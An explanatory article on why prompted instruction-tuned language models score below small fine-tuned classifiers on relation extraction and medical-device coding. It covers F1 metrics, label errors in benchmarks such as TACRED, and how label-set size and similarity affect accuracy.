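# Why instruction-tuned language models fall short on rare tasks and large label sets

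## What are instruction tuning, large label sets and the long tail?

Instruction tuning is the further training of a pretrained language model on many tasks written as instructions with desired answers. It turns a program that continues text into one that does what a user asks, and it is a large part of why one model can translate a letter, summarise a contract and write code without separate training for each job. But on tasks such as sorting sentences into dozens of relation types or accident reports into a thousand codes, instruction-tuned models often do worse than far smaller models trained for that one task. One explanation, proposed in 2023, is that such tasks rarely appear in instruction-tuning data.

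### From continuing text to following instructions

Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous quantity of text. At every position, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Grammar, facts and style all help with prediction, so the network learns a good deal of each. It uses them to continue text. Given a question, it may well produce another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

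Instruction tuning uses much the same procedure as pretraining, but on different data. Each example pairs a request (say, "Is this review positive or negative?" followed by the review) with the desired answer, and training adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. If the mix of tasks is wide enough, the model also follows requests for tasks outside the mix, though how far this ability extends is contested. The coverage gap is the difference between the tasks in instruction-tuning data and the tasks people later ask the model to do. Commercial assistants go through more training after this stage, for instance on human ratings, but people usually still call them instruction-tuned.

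A user can give an instruction-tuned model a new classification task without training it further. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction, the item to classify, and usually the label set, which is the fixed list of answers the classifier must choose from. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples. Neither changes the model's weights, so the examples affect only the answers to prompts that contain them. The examples can be chosen to suit each item. For *MADE*, a benchmark built from reports of accidents with medical devices, Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) searched the training data for the ten past reports most similar to each new one and put them in the prompt with their codes.

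Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and needs labelled examples of the task, often many of them. MADE, for example, has 298,825 training reports.

The usual alternative to a prompted language model is a fine-tuned encoder, a small model such as RoBERTa that classifies text rather than generating it. An encoder processes the whole text at once, interpreting each word using the words on both sides of it. Developers add a final layer with one output per label and train the whole model on labelled examples. The resulting classifier can only choose labels from the given set, and it returns a probability for each one. However, developers have to retrain it whenever they add or redefine a label.

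By contrast, a language model that writes its answer can be given a new label by adding one line to the prompt, but nothing forces it to keep to the list. Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, compared prompted and fine-tuned models on nine sets of relation-extraction items and counted any off-list answer as wrong. Their small models were mostly fine-tuned language models with 360 million to 3 billion parameters (weights), so a "small trained model" need not be an encoder.

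### Forty-two labels, then a thousand

Relation extraction means deciding which relation from a fixed list a sentence states between two marked entities. A standard dataset for it is TACRED, which Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling* (2017), built from news and web text with the help of crowd workers. It has 41 relations and a no-relation class, the answer for inputs that fit none of them. A miniature item, with a sentence from *Re-TACRED* (2021), a revision of the dataset, looks like this:

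- Sentence: "John Doe lives in Miami."
- Subject and object: John Doe, a person; Miami, a city.
- Candidate labels: 41 relations, among them per:city_of_birth, per:cities_of_residence, per:spouse, per:title and org:founded_by, plus no_relation.
- Right answer: per:cities_of_residence.

Real items are longer, about 36 tokens on average, and harder. One sentence in the dataset reads, "Baldwin declined further comment, and said JetBlue chief executive Dave Barger was unavailable." The marked entities are a person and a job title, and the right answer is no_relation. That makes sense if Baldwin is the marked person, since the title belongs to Barger. A classifier that answers per:title because a name and a title appear in the same sentence would get this item wrong.

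The crowd workers who labeled TACRED had an easier task than choosing among all 42 labels. According to *TACRED Revisited* (2020), they chose only among suggested relations that fit the types of the two entities, or no_relation. For a person and a city, the options were place of birth, place of residence, place of death and no_relation. Christou and Tsoumakas left the entity types out of their TACRED prompts, so their models had to work from the sentence and the two names.

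Label names can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues open their paper with an example in which Mike Penner leaves behind "his former wife, Times sportswriter Lisa Dillman". The correct relation between the two is per:spouse because, according to a footnote, former spouses count. A rule like this, which annotators followed but the label's name does not state, is an annotation convention.

Coding the reports in MADE is a task with over a thousand possible answers. Manufacturers, hospitals and others report accidents with medical devices to regulators, and coders attach standard codes to the free text. Muaz, Janjua and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for LLM-Guided and ISO 5338-Aligned Data Engineering* that the codes are meant to make a battery failure in an insulin pump count as the same thing in the United States and in Europe, and to help regulators notice when one code keeps coming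 up. The codes come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), whose *Considerations for the Selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology* (2026) works through an example of what a coder does.

In one of IMDRF's cases, a patient with a hip implant falls during intensive sport and complains of pain. An x-ray shows that the stem of the implant has broken, and surgeons replace it. The coder records the device problem as A0401 (Break) and the symptom as E2330 (Pain), but must leave out E2007, the code for a fall, because a problem with the device did not cause the fall. The word "fall" in a report is therefore not enough to decide whether E2007 applies. The code is correct in another IMDRF case, where a wheelchair malfunctions and its user falls.

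MADE uses 1,154 codes for device problems and symptoms, arranged in three levels. Agarwal and colleagues add every parent code automatically, so under their rule the hip case would have four correct codes: A04, A0401, E23 and E2330. The average report has almost nine. Many codes are close in meaning. For example, Material Fragmentation (A040103) is one level below Break, and IMDRF prefers it when small pieces come off a device, because coders should pick the most specific term that fits. A code like "E2330" is also an opaque label, meaning a reader can't tell from the name when to apply it. A prompt therefore has to include definitions as well as codes, and more than a thousand of them make it long.

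### Three kinds of rarity

"Long tail" is a loose name for the many rare items in a collection where a few items are very common. Writers on language models apply the term to tasks, classes and facts, but evidence about one of these is not evidence about the others.

Instruction-tuning data contains many requests to summarise an article or answer a question, but it may contain few requests to choose among 42 relations between two marked names. The 2023 explanation concerns this long tail of rare tasks.

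A class can be rare in a dataset. Agarwal and colleagues group MADE's codes by how often they occur in the training reports. The most common group has 144 codes that each occur in more than 1% of the reports, and the rarest has 181 codes that each occur in less than 0.01%, or fewer than 30 of the nearly 300,000 reports. A fine-tuned model has few examples of the rarest codes to learn from, even if the task as a whole is familiar.

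Some facts and kinds of text are rare in pretraining data, such as a minor official's birthplace or the jargon of a technical trade. In these cases the model lacks knowledge or vocabulary, whatever the task.

A dataset can have one of these kinds of rarity without the others. TACRED consists largely of news, which is ordinary text, so if models do badly on it, unfamiliar text is probably not the reason. Device reports read oddly to an outsider, but the US Food and Drug Administration has published millions of them (5.5 million in MADE's source data after the removal of duplicates). Pretraining data may well include such reports, even though MADE's rarest codes appear in few of them. Judging whether a post in a little-written language is positive or negative is a common task with two common classes, but the text is rare. These kinds of rarity also need different remedies. More varied instructions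 might help with a rare task, but a model would not learn from them what a code means when that code appears in only a dozen reports.

### Counting right answers

Comparing models on such tasks takes some care, because the obvious measure, accuracy (the share of items answered correctly), rewards a model for ignoring everything rare. Suppose 100 sentences, with invented figures. Eighteen state someone's job title, two state a marriage and 80 state no relation. A model answers as follows:

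| Relation | True cases | Model's answers | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| per:title | 18 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| per:spouse | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Both pooled | 20 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the true cases that it found. On job titles the model is never wrong but misses a third of them. On marriages it finds one of the two at the cost of seven false alarms. F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. In terms of counts:

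F1 = 2 × correct ÷ (model's answers + true cases)

Micro-F1 pools the decisions for all classes before applying the formula, which gives 0.65 here. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, (0.80 + 0.20) ÷ 2 = 0.50, so the two marriages count as much as the 18 job titles. Accuracy is 86% if the seven false alarms all fall on sentences without a relation and the model answers no_relation for every case it misses.

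If the model stops predicting marriages and answers no_relation instead, accuracy rises to 92% and micro-F1 to 0.75, but macro-F1 falls to 0.40. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone needs to find the marriages, and a single reported score can hide the trade-off. MADE's main metric is macro-F1, which gives its 181 rarest codes more total weight than its 144 most common.

Both F1 scores in the example leave no_relation out of the average. The reason is clear in TACRED, where 78.6% of items carry that label by Christou and Tsoumakas's count. A program that always answers no_relation would be 78.6% accurate without extracting any relations, but its F1 over the 41 positive relations would be zero. Mistakes involving no_relation still count as errors, since naming a relation where none exists is a wrong answer and answering no_relation where one exists is a miss.

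When every item has exactly one label, micro-F1 over all classes equals accuracy, because each error counts as a false positive for the predicted label and a false negative for the correct one. If micro-F1 is computed over all 42 TACRED labels, a program that always answers "no relation" therefore scores 0.786, which would be a very good score on the positive relations alone.

Small fine-tuned models can outscore large prompted ones. Christou and Tsoumakas averaged positive-class micro-F1 over seven general relation-extraction benchmarks. A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters scored 0.83, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, prompted zero-shot, scored 0.69. On MADE, Agarwal and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (37 billion active at a time). Its prompt included the ten similar reports and the code definitions, so it contained every possible answer.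 DeepSeek-R1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.48, while a fine-tuned encoder with 400 million parameters, about 1,700 times fewer, reached 0.51. The margin is small, and GPT-5 tied with the best fine-tuned model at 0.54, so size and reasoning do help. Still, the encoder chose codes slightly better than DeepSeek-R1, which can work through hard open-ended questions in mathematics and programming that the encoder has no way to answer.

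## How far behind are language models on relation extraction?

On average across seven general benchmarks, GPT-5.4 scores 15 points of F1 (0.15) below a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on relation extraction, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 18 points below it. Both trail it on every benchmark. Some of the gap comes from the tests, because the large models answered with reasoning off and many of the reference answers are wrong.

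### Nine benchmarks and one prompt

These figures come from Christou and Tsoumakas, who in April 2026 tested both models on the 92,759 test items of nine benchmarks. Seven benchmarks use news, Wikipedia and other general text. The other two are literary. Biographical has sentences about people's lives, and PG-Fiction has passages from novels. The label sets range from 4 to 268 relations. The test items mark the entities in advance. A system working on raw text would also have to find the entities and decide which pairs to consider, and most pairs have no relation.

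The prompt instructed the model to output one relation and nothing else, and added, "You MUST choose exactly one label from this allowed set". It then listed the label names in sorted order, without definitions, followed by the sentence, the two names and a question about how they were related, in one of ten randomly chosen wordings. Even with the 268 relations of the REBEL benchmark, the whole prompt was only about 1,000 tokens.

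A program compared the first line of each answer with the label in the dataset, ignoring capitalization, extra spaces and surrounding quotation marks. It accepted only exact matches, so it marked synonyms wrong, along with correct labels that had an explanation on the same line.

The small language models were trained on up to 200,000 examples pooled from the seven general benchmarks. The table shows two of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, next to a RoBERTa encoder that Christou and Tsoumakas trained separately on each benchmark. All scores are micro-F1 over the positive relations.

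| Benchmark | Relations | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen2.5, 0.5B, tuned | Llama 3.2, 3B, tuned | RoBERTa, 125M, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACRED | 41 | 0.531 | 0.445 | 0.647 | 0.694 | 0.645 |
| SemEval | 9, each in two directions | 0.710 | 0.709 | 0.856 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| CoNLL04 | 5 | 0.926 | 0.919 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| NYT11 | 24 | 0.649 | 0.692 | 0.792 | 0.828 | 0.817 |
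| GIDS | 4 | 0.791 | 0.799 | 0.883 | 0.844 | 0.850 |
| Re-DocRED | 96 | 0.559 | 0.523 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.713 |
| REBEL | 268 | 0.684 | 0.547 | 0.901 | 0.921 | 0.888 |
| Average | | 0.693 | 0.662 | 0.828 | 0.844 | 0.826 |

GPT-5.4 trails the tuned Llama by 5 points on GIDS, by 24 on REBEL and by 16 to 18 on four of the other five datasets. RoBERTa does about as well as the small language models. All three small models trained on examples of the task.

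The CoNLL04 row shows that some of what the trained models learned has little to do with reading the text. Each of the dataset's five relations goes with exactly one ordered pair of entity types, and the prompts include the types, so a lookup table from type pairs to relations would score 1.000. GPT-5.4 was given the same types, but without training examples it had no way to learn that they determine the relation.

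The comparison in the table is uneven because the two small language models had two worked examples in every prompt and the large models had none. Christou and Tsoumakas therefore also trained and tested Llama without examples. It scored 0.821 on average and still beat both large models on all seven benchmarks. The 15-point gap is also unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test items, since its 95% interval runs from 14.5 to 15.6 points. However, Christou and Tsoumakas trained each small model only once, so differences of a point or two among them mean little.

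On the literary benchmarks, the gap ranges from modest to very large. A 3-billion-parameter model tuned on literary data scored 0.92 on Biographical, against 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.73 for Claude. On PG-Fiction, which has 137 relations, it scored 0.75, while the two large models scored 0.32 and 0.33.

### A shortfall, with a few collapses

The two large models fall short on relation extraction, but they don't collapse. On REBEL, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 when choosing among 268 relation names given without definitions, while always guessing the most common relation would score 0.17. Its weakest result among the general benchmarks was 0.53 on TACRED, where the best published encoders that Christou and Tsoumakas cite reach 0.71 and 0.73.

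Performance did collapse in some cases in the same study, but for reasons that have little to do with understanding relations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an answer from the label list less than 11% of the time on the general benchmarks, and Christou and Tsoumakas left it out of the main comparison. The likely cause is that their requests capped each answer at 64 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers, so it may often have reached the cap before giving a label. The result is therefore not good evidence that Gemini can't tell a birthplace from a residence.

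Some fine-tuned models also failed badly. A version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, trained on seven label sets at once, averaged 0.28 on the general benchmarks and 0.03 on TACRED. It answered TACRED items with relation names from Wikidata, a public database whose relations appear in another of the training sets, even though the prompt listed TACRED's own labels. The same model averaged 0.82 when it was trained and tested with two worked examples in each prompt. In another of the 30 combinations of model and training data, SmolLM3 scored zero because it began writing out its reasoning where the label should have been.

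A very low F1 can also result from a test in which few items contain a relation. Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026), in *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction*, raised the F1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 27.6 to 29.0 (out of 100) on a few-shot version of TACRED, the best result so far for that model. Each round of the test offers five candidate relations with one example of each, and in 97% of rounds none of the five is right. In an invented example, a model finds 70% of the true relations and wrongly reports one in 5% of the items that have none. If a fifth of 10,000 items state a relation, its F1 is 0.74. If only 3% do, its F1 is 0.42, because its 485 false alarms outnumber its 210 correct answers. An F1 of 0.29 on such a test therefore can't be compared directly with an F1 of 0.53 on ordinary TACRED.

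### Legal relations and newer models

Christou and Tsoumakas compared models on widely used English benchmarks, while *LexRel* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new benchmark built from Chinese civil court cases. Its 265 relation types are ties that the law recognises, such as a particular kind of contract or liability for an injury. The model gets the court's findings of fact and the list of types, and must name the relations that hold, which court documents seldom state outright.

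Without training, OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did best, with a micro-F1 of 0.76. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.69, GPT-4o 0.67, Claude Sonnet 4 0.59, DeepSeek-V3 0.56 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 0.26. Macro-F1 was much lower, at 0.44 for o3-mini and 0.05 for the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Models often mistook ordinary dealings between people for legal relations, an error that affected 29% of o3-mini's predictions and 81% of the smaller Llama's.

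These scores resemble the ones on REBEL, but they measure a different gap because no model in the study was trained on expert labels. Cai and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label 5,500 further cases, showing it the full judgments with the courts' reasoning, and fine-tuned small models on the result. Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters rose from 0.58 to 0.73. That put it ahead of R1, which saw only the facts at test time, but o3-mini, a prompted model, still scored highest.

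LexRel also has weaknesses. Its prompt, in English translation, asks for the legal relations in the text and then for "only" the most important one. The 1,140 cases contain 1,863 relations, so a model that followed the second instruction could find at most 61% of them. DeepSeek-V3 drafted the labels, and six people with law degrees corrected them. When a senior expert checked 300 cases, agreement with the other annotators was 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If trained lawyers disagree that often, a model cannot be expected to score near 1.

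In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) tested two successors to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on a related task. Given two dictionary definitions, the model predicts how the things they define are related, for instance whether one is a kind of the other, a part of it or its opposite. It receives each pair in both orders and gets credit only if its two answers are correct and consistent.

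The newer models Luna and Terra scored macro-F1s of 0.48 and 0.43, against 0.35 for a small trained classifier, but only one of the 17 language models in the zero-shot test beat the classifier by a statistically significant margin. On part-and-whole pairs, the classifier scored 0.31, Terra 0.18 and Luna 0.01. The task draws on knowledge of word meanings and does not involve finding a relation in a sentence, so a good result would not prove that the newer models have closed the gap on TACRED. Cao and colleagues ran every model with reasoning off, as Christou and Tsoumakas in effect did with GPT-5.4.

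### Reasoning settings and exact matching

Christou and Tsoumakas left the reasoning setting at its default, which for GPT-5.4 is no reasoning. They describe this as a low-overhead configuration, not the best the models can do. The 64-token cap would have left little room for reasoning anyway.

LexRel gives some idea of how much that might matter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, beat V3 by 13 points. V3 found slightly more of the true relations (78% against 75%), but only 44% of its answers were correct, compared with 65% of R1's. A gain of that size on the general English benchmarks would close most of the gap. But LexRel tests a different task, on Chinese legal cases, and R1's training differs from V3's in more than reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence.

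Exact matching may also explain part of the gap. On the two literary benchmarks, 13% of GPT-5.4's answers and 10% of Claude's were not on the label list, compared with 0.1% for the best tuned models. Some of these answers may have been right in substance. Christou and Tsoumakas concede that they cannot separate wrong answers from badly formed ones here, and that a system that only permits listed labels would remove the doubt. Still, the prompt listed the labels, and someone filling a database needs those exact labels. For that purpose, an answer off the list is a failure even if it is right in substance.

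The problem was much larger in an older test that required more than a label. In 2023, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, gave a version of GPT-3 twelve worked examples and asked it to write out all the relations in a text. The model also had to find the entities, so a correct answer could differ from the dataset's in many small ways. They tested it on CoNLL04, with the five relations named in the prompt, and on ADE, a collection of medical reports that pairs drugs with side effects.

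They first scored the answers by exact match, then showed each mismatch to three crowd workers. If GPT-3 had produced a relation that the dataset lacked, the workers judged whether it could "be reasonably derived from the text". If GPT-3 seemed to have missed a relation, they judged whether a reader could infer it from what GPT-3 had written. They overturned the benchmark's judgment only if all three workers disagreed with it.

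The workers accepted about half of GPT-3's supposedly false answers, 108 of 209 on ADE and 92 of 183 on CoNLL04. They also found about a third of the supposedly missing relations in its output, 136 of 417 on ADE and 56 of 152 on CoNLL04. Many of the mismatches were trivial. In one medical report, GPT-3 wrote "methotrexate" where the dataset had the abbreviation "hdmtx". In a sentence about Lee Harvey Oswald's death, it gave the relation between Jack Ruby and Oswald as "Shoot" where the dataset had "Kill".

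For a third dataset, drawn from the New York Times, they had workers check the answers of Flan-T5, a smaller Google model that they had fine-tuned. The workers accepted 37% of the answers that the dataset counted as wrong. In one case, the dataset listed the evangelist Billy Graham as the child of his son Franklin, so the model's correct answer was counted as an error.

The workers could be too generous, though. One sentence quotes a politician on Turks who have lost hope of joining Europe, and the model answered that Turkey was an administrative division of Europe. All three workers accepted this answer.

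After the re-scoring, GPT-3 reached 76.5 on CoNLL04 and 82.7 on ADE, just above the best earlier trained system at 75.4 and 82.2. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that language models should be the default approach to relation extraction. But they took the earlier systems' scores from publications and did not re-check those systems' mistakes. Corrections raise trained models' scores too, as the history of TACRED shows, so GPT-3's narrow lead may come from re-scoring only its outputs.

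On the New York Times data, which has 24 relations, GPT-3 was about 30 points behind. Wadhwa and colleagues attributed this gap to the limit on prompt length, since descriptions of all the relations would not fit. Prompts can now be long enough, but GPT-5.4 is still 18 points behind the tuned Llama on the NYT11 benchmark, which also has 24 relations.

Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that half the "false" answers were acceptable does not apply to the 2026 results. Christou and Tsoumakas marked the entities and asked only for a label, so a correct answer was much less likely to be marked wrong for its wording. However, language models may have seen the benchmarks during pretraining, which would inflate their scores. When Wadhwa and colleagues tested 200 new Reuters headlines from June 2023, the share of GPT-3's answers that were correct fell from 78% to 62%, and the share for their fine-tuned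 Flan-T5 fell from 81% to 75%. They could not tell whether the cause was leaked test data or a change in the kind of text.

### Errors in the answer key

Roughly half of the nine benchmarks have labels that people did not assign sentence by sentence. The usual method starts from a database of facts. If the database records that a person comes from a country, a program finds sentences that mention both and labels each one with the nationality relation. This saves annotation work, but the label is wrong whenever a sentence mentions the two names for some other reason. In the New York Times data that Wadhwa and colleagues used, one sentence about Tony Blair's case for the war in Iraq mentions Saddam Hussein. Its labels say that Hussein was born in Iraq, died there and had Iraqi nationality, which are all true but not stated in the sentence. Sebastian Riedel and colleagues estimated in 2010 that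 about 31% of the labels in such data were wrong, as *TACRED Revisited* notes, though their estimate covered only three relations.

Errors like these can hurt prompted models more than fine-tuned ones. A fine-tuned model can learn the labelling program's patterns, for example that a politician and a country in one sentence usually get the label for nationality. A prompted model that relies only on the sentence gives a different answer and is marked wrong. This may explain part of the small models' lead on NYT11, GIDS and REBEL, whose labels come from databases. It cannot explain all of it, because GPT-5.4 also trails by 17 points on SemEval, which people labelled by hand.

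PG-Fiction is the most doubtful case. GPT-4o labelled its passages using 137 relations, although its instructions gave a fixed list of 48. The small models were both trained and tested on GPT-4o's labels, an advantage that Christou and Tsoumakas acknowledge. When they re-scored the test with only the 48 intended relations, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.32 to 0.44, while the best tuned model went from 0.75 to 0.76. Presumably GPT-5.4 had often picked one of the 90 stray labels listed in its prompt, and the new scoring no longer counted those picks as false positives. The re-scoring removes about 11 points of a 43-point gap.

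Biographical is cleaner but still has problems. Christou and Tsoumakas call it human-annotated, but the paper that introduced it has "semi-supervised" in its title, a term for data that people label only in part. About 23% of its test items also appear word for word in the training data. Removing them lowered the best tuned model's score from 0.92 to 0.90 and GPT-5.4's from 0.83 to 0.82, which left a gap of about 8 points.

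TACRED was expected to avoid such trouble because crowd workers had read every sentence. Zhang and colleagues, who built it, checked 300 random items and judged 93.3% of the labels correct. Yet by 2020 the best models had stalled at an F1 of 71.5, and *TACRED Revisited* investigated why. It used the predictions of 49 models to select 1,923 "challenging" test items, which at least half of the models had got wrong. Linguistically trained annotators rechecked these items, along with 427 easy ones for comparison. They changed the label of 49.9% of the challenging items and 8.9% of the easy ones.

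Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. For the sentence "Alan Gross was arrested at the Havana airport", crowd workers labeled Havana as a city where Gross lived. Another sentence describes a magazine editor as the cousin of Michael Chertoff, but crowd workers chose no_relation. About half the corrections replaced a relation with no_relation, and about a third replaced no_relation with a relation.

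On the corrected test set, now known as TACREV, the average F1 of the 49 models rose from 62.1 to 70.1. The corrections changed only about 6% of the test items, but they had a large effect partly because F1 counts only positive relations, and only about 3,300 of the 15,509 items had one. The annotators also looked mainly at items where models and labels disagreed. This pushed the average up, because wrong labels that a model had matched mostly stayed uncorrected.

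A year later, *Re-TACRED* relabelled the whole dataset with new crowd workers and stricter quality checks. Workers could now report that an entity had the wrong type. In the original task, a worker who saw the Thomas More Law Center marked as a person could choose only relations that apply to people, so could not give the right answer. About 5% of a sample of 1,000 sentences had this kind of error. The new workers agreed with one another much more than the old ones (a kappa of 0.77 against 0.54). About a quarter of the old labels (23.9%) were incorrect according to the new ones, and models' F1 was 14.3 points higher on average with the new labels.

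Those two figures overstate how often the crowd workers made mistakes, because *Re-TACRED* also changed some of the relations. It adds an identity relation for sentences whose two marked words refer to the same person, such as "Holly shows off a few pieces of her jewelry". Such sentences make up nearly 10% of TACRED, and the old labels treated them inconsistently. *Re-TACRED* also merges being a member of an organisation with being its subsidiary, and broadens the relation for a company's headquarters to cover any branch. Clearer and fewer distinctions would raise a model's score even if every original label had been correct. The true error rate of TACRED therefore lies between the 6.7% that Zhang and colleagues found in their small sample and 23.9%.

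Christou and Tsoumakas scored GPT-5.4 against the original TACRED labels, and it is hard to say whether the corrected labels would widen or narrow the gap. The small models' scores would probably rise, as those of 49 earlier trained models did, but GPT-5.4's might rise further. *TACRED Revisited* examined 427 easy items, on which at least 39 of the 49 models agreed with the crowd's labels, and found 38 of those labels wrong. The trained models had evidently learned some of the crowd's mistakes. GPT-5.4 was not trained on the task and had less opportunity to learn them, so it may have lost points for correct answers on such items.

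## Does accuracy fall because there are many labels?

Prompted models tend to fall further behind trained classifiers as the label set grows, but the number of labels explains little by itself. One 2026 model beat a trained classifier on a task with 53 labels but scored 18 points below another trained classifier on a task with two labels. The gap depends more on how many labels could plausibly fit the same text and on what information the prompt includes about them.

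### One model in place of 24

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 to 2026 and replaced the central model in each with Jev, a typed decision model from TypeSafe. A typed decision model takes a text and typed questions and returns a probability for each possible answer. Jev accepts three types of question: a choice among up to 255 named options, a score on a scale of two to ten levels, or a yes/no question.

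The test items, label definitions and measure of success stayed as close as possible to those in the original papers. Šuppa and Kopčan wrote a question for each task, quoted the paper's label definitions in it, and gave no worked examples. They chose the papers and finalized the questions before running Jev on any test item. This gave them 46 English test sets, each with a published score to compare against. Jev counts as matching the published method if its score is no more than half a point below the published one.

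Jev matched the published score on 12 of the 46 test sets. On the median test set it reached 86% of the published score, and this share tended to fall as the number of labels grew. The median share was 87% for test sets with at most ten labels and 61% for those with a hundred or more. Jev matched the published score on five of the six test sets with two labels and on none of the five with over 300. The rank correlation between the number of labels and Jev's share was −0.48, where −1 would mean that every larger label set brought a lower share. Typed decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly did well and badly on the same test sets.

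The evidence for the trend is weaker than these figures suggest. Seven test sets have a hundred labels or more. Three use a catalogue of 737 computer-attack techniques, one uses MADE's 1,154 medical-device codes, and one has 352 relations from Wikidata. Jev scored exactly zero on the other two, which contain requests to a virtual assistant, with 150 and 175 possible intents (what the user wants).

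Jev scored zero on CLINC150, a test with 150 intents, because of how the score is measured. Its first choice was right 92.6% of the time, but the published score is the share of requests for which a procedure called conformal prediction narrows the candidates to a single intent. The procedure can narrow the candidates only if the right intent gets a probability above zero on about 99% of a set of calibration items. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and the right intent came out as 0.00 on 1.8% of those items, so the procedure kept all 150 candidates for every request.

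Without the two assistant tests the median is still 0.61, but it comes from five test sets in three papers. Each of the five has more than 255 options, too many for Jev to take as a single choice. Šuppa and Kopčan asked about the 352 relations in two halves and then asked a final question. They asked a separate yes/no question about each of the 737 attack techniques. For MADE, they worked down the hierarchy from general codes to specific ones, so one mistake on a general code could rule out every specific code below it. Some of the shortfall may therefore come from how they split the questions.

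Jev was also compared with weaker methods on the small label sets. Eight of the 46 published methods had not trained on the task's labelled data, and Jev matched all eight. These include the methods on all five two-label tests that Jev won, most of which involve judging whether a statement is factually correct. On the sixth two-label test, which involves judging whether advice from Reddit is safe, the published method had trained on labelled examples, and Jev lost by 18 points. The other 38 methods, including all five on tasks with over 300 labels, had trained on the task's labelled data, and Jev matched four of them.

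The fairer comparison therefore includes only tasks whose published method involved training. The table shows ten such tasks in which the model picks one label per item.

| Task | Labels | Jev | Published method | Jev's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this life advice safe? | 2 | 78.4 | 96.5 | 0.81 |
| Stance of a tweet towards a target | 3 | 60.7 | 81.2 | 0.75 |
| Area of computer science | 7 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 1.01 |
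| Field of research | 19 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 0.93 |
| Topic within language technology | 21 | 95.0 | 89.3 | 1.06 |
| Request to a bank | 39 | 71.2 | 83.2 | 0.86 |
| arXiv category of an abstract | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 | 1.13 |
| Relation in a news sentence | 56 | 19.6 | 94.9 | 0.21 |
| Request to a virtual assistant | 76 | 86.0 | 95.7 | 0.90 |
| Relation in a Wikipedia sentence | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 | 0.61 |

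The measures differ from row to row (accuracy, F1 and, for the news relations, precision among the most confident answers), so the share is only a rough guide. Even so, it does not appear to decline steadily across the first nine rows.

### Why 53 labels went well

Four rows of the table come from one 2024 paper on sorting scientific abstracts. Jev labeled 91% of the abstracts correctly with 7 labels, 53% with 19, 95% with 21 and 79% with 53, so accuracy did not fall consistently as the number of labels grew. The trained model reached only 57% on the set of 19 research fields, so most of the difficulty there lies in the labels or the texts and affects every method.

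The labels in these tasks are names of subjects, so someone who reads an abstract about galaxies can guess its category without a rulebook. Šuppa and Kopčan call such labels plain, meaning that the name alone is enough to apply the label. This explanation is partly hindsight, because they could not tell from a task's description whether its labels would prove plain.

Jev's lead also depends on how much training data the competing method had. The published method for the 53 arXiv categories had trained on 50 labelled examples, a number researchers usually count per label, and the one for the 21 topics had trained on five. Jev beat them by 8.9 and 5.7 points. On the other two tasks where Jev matched a trained method, that method had the full training data, and Jev led by 0.6 points on one and tied on the other. A classifier for the 53 categories might well have caught up with Jev if it had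 trained on the full data.

The news relations task has almost the same number of labels, 56, but the result was the opposite. Jev scored 19.6 against the trained model's 94.9. Jev saw only relation names from the Freebase database, such as a path for a person's nationality. The labels also come from that database, as in the other New York Times data, so the trained model may have gained from learning patterns in how the labelling program assigns labels. Šuppa and Kopčan list the cause of this shortfall as unclear, and they attribute only four of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to large or opaque label sets.

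### What independent mistakes would predict

The intuition that more labels must mean more errors comes from a simple model. Suppose each wrong label has a 1% chance of scoring higher than the right one, independently of the other wrong labels. The classifier is correct only if none of them does, so with K labels

accuracy = 0.99^(K − 1)

This gives an accuracy of 91% with 10 labels, 66% with TACRED's 42, 37% with 100, and 7% with REBEL's 268 relations, because each added label brings another small chance of confusion.

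Real models do much better than the formula predicts on large label sets. It predicts 22% accuracy for CLINC150's 150 intents, but Jev's first choice was right 92.6% of the time. For the formula to give 92.6%, each wrong intent would need a chance of about 0.05%. F1 is not the same as accuracy, but GPT-5.4's F1 of 0.68 on REBEL is also far above the predicted 7%.

A longer list of labels lowers accuracy mainly when it adds labels that are easily confused with the right one. In the Banking77 dataset, which has 77 intents, a customer's question about where a new card is might fit either "card arrival" or "card delivery estimate", but "top up failed" clearly wouldn't. Suppose that every text has two similar wrong labels, each with a 5% chance of being chosen over the right one, and that every other wrong label has a 0.01% chance. Accuracy is then 90% with 10 labels and 89% with 100. If the 100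 labels include six similar wrong labels for each text instead of two, accuracy falls to 73%.

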